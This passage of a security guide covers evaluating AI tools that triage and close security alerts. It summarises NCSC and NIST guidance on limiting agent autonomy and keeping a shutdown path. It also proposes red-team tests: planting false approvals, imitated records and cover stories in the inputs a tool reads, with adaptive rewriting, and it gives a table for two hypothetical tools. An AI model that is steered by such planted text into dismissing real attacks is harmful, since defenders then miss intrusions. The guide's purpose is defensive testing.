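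Reviewers also need enough time. Someone who has to approve 500 dismissals in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. Narisetty and colleagues warn of approval fatigue when a system asks people to confirm too many actions, and that an attacker can try to deceive the reviewer too. A team could reserve full reviews for alerts on its most important machines and for cases where the model relied on text an outsider could have written.

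### Official guidance

Official bodies mostly favour limiting what a system can do over trying to recognise manipulated inputs. David C recommends ordinary, non-AI safeguards that restrict the system's actions, and warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He adds that a language model may not be suitable for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The NCSC extended this advice to AI agents in August 2026. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the guidance tells organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing technical controls, and not to rely on the model's built-in safety features. It also calls for a way to shut the agent down and a separate identity for each agent. A separate identity would let a SOC see which changes its agent made and withdraw the agent's access without disrupting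 anyone else's. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) lists sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls among the recommendations. The guidance is interim, and the NCSC plans to replace it with a formal version.

In the United States, NIST published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. According to NIST, the draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A triage agent needs the first two because it is both a defence and a system that attackers can target. The comment period ended in January 2026, and NCCoE's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the comments as under review, so vendors can't yet claim to meet a final version.

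According to David C. Narisetty and colleagues, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models and warns that a model used to detect injections is itself open to injection.

### A test before the tool closes alerts

A team can measure how often a particular tool misses attacks on the team's network by testing it on alerts with known answers that neither the vendor nor the people who adjust the tool have seen. This guidance can't be used to predict that rate.

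The attack alerts should come from staged or recorded attacks that the team replays through its own SIEM. They should cover later stages of an attack, such as stolen logins and copied data, because ALERT-BENCH's many web scans show how one easy kind of attack can dominate a score. The benign alerts should come from the team's own queue, and two analysts should agree on each answer. The tool should have to search for the evidence itself, as it would in normal use.

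The team then reruns the attack alerts with planted text, such as false approvals, imitated records and cover stories, in each channel the tool reads. It should confirm that the planted text reached the model, because a search may have left it out. The team also needs benign alerts with genuine approvals and maintenance notes, to catch a tool that escalates every alert containing such text.

The results for two hypothetical tools might look like this:

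| Test | Alerts | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts as recorded: dismissed | 300 | 6 (2%) | 12 (4%) |
| The same alerts with planted inputs: dismissed | 300 | 60 (20%) | 15 (5%) |
| Benign alerts as recorded: escalated | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 250 (25%) |
| Benign alerts with genuine notes: escalated | 200 | 24 (12%) | 60 (30%) |

On the recorded alerts, Tool A misses fewer attacks and creates less work than Tool B. Planted inputs make Tool A miss ten times as many attacks, while Tool B's results barely change. But Tool B would send analysts about 150 more alerts for every 1,000 benign ones, and at Kohgadai's average of 75 minutes each, those would take nearly 190 hours. A team without that much time might choose Tool A and let it close only the types of alert in which outsiders can't write any of the text. A single accuracy score wouldn't show this trade-off, so the team should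 set separate limits for misses and workload before it sees the results.

When measuring how often a tool dismisses real attack alerts, the number of separate attacks matters as much as the number of alerts. If the tool dismissed none of 300 unrelated attack alerts, its true miss rate would probably be below 1%. If the 300 alerts came from only ten attacks, alerts from the same attack would resemble one another, and the evidence might be closer to ten cases than 300. Ten cases with no misses are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 26%.

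Many defences did badly against adaptive attacks, so tests need more than fixed planted inputs. A tester who knows the tool's design should have a set number of attempts to rewrite each input that fails to manipulate the tool, and the team should record the attack success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. The tester knows more than an outsider would, so an attack that first succeeds on the hundredth attempt is less serious than one that succeeds on the first.

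The test should also cover cases where a model or search returns no answer. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an article promoting the vendor Exaforce, suggests asking whether the system pauses or carries on when data is missing. A team can check this by disconnecting a log source during the test. Refusals, timeouts and failed searches should all leave the alert open.

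To judge the results, the team needs the same figures for its current process. If its analysts never open 28% of alerts, the average in Prophet's 2026 survey, and skip alerts at random, they miss at least 28% of attack alerts. A tool that missed 5% even with planted inputs would be an improvement, provided analysts had time for everything it escalated.

A tool that passes the test can first run alongside the analysts without closing any alerts. Help Net Security recommends giving it more autonomy as it builds a record of accurate conclusions. Almost all the alerts in that record will be benign, so it gives little evidence of how often the tool misses attacks unless the team keeps adding staged ones. The team should also hold back some test cases, because those it has studied to adjust the tool are no longer sealed, and it will need to test again whenever the vendor changes the model.
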